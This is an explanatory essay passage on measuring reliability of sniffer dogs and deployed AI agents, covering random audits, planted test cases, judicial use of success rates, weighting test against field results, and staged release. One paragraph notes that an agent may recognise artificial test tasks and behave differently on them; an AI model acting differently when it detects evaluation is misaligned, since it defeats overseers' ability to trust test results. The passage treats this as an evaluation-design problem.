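### Checking what the dog or agent passed

Randomly searching places where a dog gave no alert can reveal that it misses things nobody thought to plant in a test. Airports seem well suited to this because other equipment screens the passengers a dog has cleared. However, TSA officials told DHS OIG that some airports used dogs to speed up the queue, sending passengers through metal detectors instead of body scanners once a dog had sniffed them. Metal detectors are a weaker check, so this practice could leave more of the dogs' misses undetected.

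When targets are rare, random checks need very large samples. Suppose an AI agent examines 100,000 payments and flags 1,000, of which 200 are fraudulent. Staff then check 2,000 of the other 99,000 at random and find two frauds. This suggests that the agent missed about 99 frauds in all and has a detection rate of 67 percent. But with only two frauds in the sample, the true number missed could be anywhere from 12 to about 360, so the detection rate could be from 36 to 94 percent.

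Planting 100 invented frauds gives a more precise answer for much less work. If the agent catches 85 of them, its detection rate for frauds like these is probably between 76 and 91 percent. But staff will invent the kinds of fraud they already know about, so that rate may not apply to other kinds. A firm therefore has good reason to use both planted frauds and random checks. If a random check turns up a new kind of fraud, staff can plant copies of it the following month.

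Checking more of the payments the agent was least sure about would also help, as long as the staff allow for this when they calculate the overall rate.

### Success rates in court

Police hold field records that judges seldom see. Since at least 2009, some legal scholars have argued that police should have to show judges how often their searches succeed, and that judges should be free to use these success rates when they issue a warrant or review an earlier search.

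*Systemic Facts* (Crespo, 2016) explains that courts struggle to regulate police partly because judges decide one case at a time and so have little chance to see patterns. A judge who hears about one empty search may find the handler's explanation plausible, but would find it less convincing if data from many cases showed that the handler had given it for 40 empty searches in a row.

De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed more than 33,000 warrants in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), so researchers can evidently assemble records on a large scale. But police usually search a car without a warrant after a dog alerts, so a court would have to obtain records of those searches from the police.

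A single dog's record is often too short to mean much, but data from other dogs can help. Suppose that similar dogs have an average hit rate of 50 percent, and that they vary enough that this average should count as much as 20 of a dog's own alerts. Payk, the Idaho dog, had three finds in seven alerts, or 43 percent. Adding these to the ten finds in 20 alerts that represent the average gives 13 in 27, or 48 percent, so a judge should lower the initial 50 percent estimate only slightly. If Payk had a longer record at about the same rate, such as 24 finds in 57 alerts, the estimate would fall to 44 percent.

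Officers' choice of whom to search is a harder problem, because pooling doesn't remove it. As with Lex, a high success rate may be due more to the officers' suspicions than to the dog. Judging officers by their success rates might also lead them to avoid reasonable searches that are less certain to succeed, or fail to log searches that find nothing.

Police could reduce this problem by recording every sniff, including those without an alert, and writing down their reasons for suspicion beforehand. They could also randomly select some lawfully stopped cars for a sniff, provided it didn't prolong the stop. The results would then depend much less on officers' hunches, but more innocent drivers would have their cars sniffed and perhaps searched.

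Some scholars would go further and set a minimum percentage for probable cause, which Kerr opposes in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*. Judges could use success rates without settling that dispute. If only 10 percent of 500 searches after a dog's alerts had found drugs, judges would have good reason to doubt its next alert, whether or not the law set a threshold.

### One estimate from two records

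A firm with both test results and field results has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 test tasks. After release, the firm checks a random sample of 80 real tasks and finds that the agent did 60 of them correctly, or 75 percent.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any evidence arrives. In practice, this means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. If *w* is the weight given to each test task, the estimated success rate in the field is:

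(1 + 95*w* + 60) / (2 + 100*w* + 80)

| Weight on each test task | 100 test tasks count as | Estimated field success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 field tasks | 85.7% | 80 to 90% |
| One fifth | 20 field tasks | 78.4% | 70 to 86% |
| None | 0 field tasks | 74.4% | 64 to 83% |

Statisticians call this discounting method a power prior. Counting the test in full, as in the first row, gives the narrowest range, but that range is probably wrong. It assumes that test tasks and real tasks are equally difficult, and a gap as large as 95 to 75 percent would almost never occur by chance if they were.

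The firm has to learn the right weight from how well earlier tests predicted performance in the field, because these two results don't show that it is one fifth. When the true success rate is about 80 percent, a random sample of 20 field tasks typically misses it by about 9 points. So if the test scores of earlier agents typically missed their field results by 9 points, a 100-task test should count about as much as 20 field tasks. If they missed by 5 points, it should count as much as 64 field tasks, and if they missed by 20 points, as much as only 4.

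If earlier scores were nearly always too high, the firm should correct for that before it applies the discount. Suppose they were 15 points too high on average, and the size of the error varied by about 9 points around that average. The firm would then treat the 95 passes as 80 and count them at one fifth, which gives an estimate of 75.5 percent.

A firm with only two or three earlier agents can't estimate the discount well, and the estimate may not apply to a very different new model. For dogs, Karpinsky and colleagues found differences of 3 to 14 points between standard searches and staged scenarios. Those differences give a first estimate, but the gap between a test and real work may be larger.

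The rarest and worst failures don't belong in this average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

### Applying these methods to agents

Firms already use some of these methods with agents, although the comparison with dogs is an inference. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 often released an agent to employees first, a simple form of staged release.

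A staged release limits the damage while a firm gathers field evidence. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 tasks a week and its agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000. A full release would produce about 100 serious mistakes in the first week, while giving the agent 1 percent of the tasks would produce about one on average. With the smaller release, the firm has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one serious mistake in the first week and a 95 percent chance within three weeks. The firm should choose the agent's tasks at random, because employees and enthusiastic early customers may use the agent differently from everyone else.

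Jane Pinelis, of the US Defense Department's AI office, favoured a similar approach at a 2022 workshop. According to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), she recommended smaller, more frequent tests in many settings instead of one big test at the end. She also strongly emphasised learning after a system is in use.

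Another speaker, Chad Bieber, warned that people can't always see what goes into and comes out of an AI system. Adding recording equipment later may change how the software works. A firm that wants to audit its agent should therefore build in the recording before the test, so that it tests the same version it releases.

Random audits have an advantage over planted tasks when a model can recognise tests. An invented customer may look artificial, and the agent may treat it differently, but an audit examines work the agent has already done for real customers. Auditors can still introduce bias, because someone who sees the agent's answer first may be inclined to agree with it, much as a handler may see the alert he expects. Auditors could reduce this bias by doing some of the tasks themselves before they look at the agent's answers.

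Audits take a lot of work. If checking one task takes 15 minutes, checking 80 takes 20 hours and gives a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points at a 75 percent success rate. Reducing the margin to 3 points requires about 800 tasks and 200 hours. The true outcome may also take a long time to appear. Pan and colleagues list delayed feedback among the difficulties of evaluating agents, and one of their cases was an agent that helped doctors get approval from insurers.

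Firms can recover some of the cost of auditing by reusing the audited tasks to test the next version. Suppose that, of the 80 audited tasks, the new version passes 12 that the old one failed and fails three that the old one passed. Both versions get the same result on the other 65, so those tasks don't show which is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the new version is probably better at these tasks. SWE-Together applies a similar idea to public testing by reconstructing real sessions with software developers.

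This kind of test can understate the agent's reliability if the firm keeps only the failures. A new version might then score 50 percent on the test but 90 percent in ordinary work. The firm also needs new tasks regularly, because developers will adjust the agent until it passes the old ones. Once the model changes, the old version's field record becomes indirect evidence too, so the firm should discount it as it would a test score.

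Real tasks often contain customers' medical, financial or other private details, and customers may not have agreed to let auditors read them. Rules against sharing sensitive data led some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues to use openly available models instead of a vendor's. Pinelis suggested transforming data so that nobody can recover a person's identity from it. Such changes can make a test less realistic, because a missing address or a muddled account history may be what made the original task difficult.

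There is little public evidence of how much these methods improve reliability. Firms usually keep data on their deployed agents private, and Pan and colleagues describe their interviews and survey as qualitative evidence of how developers work. They plan to audit deployed systems directly, which would provide better evidence.
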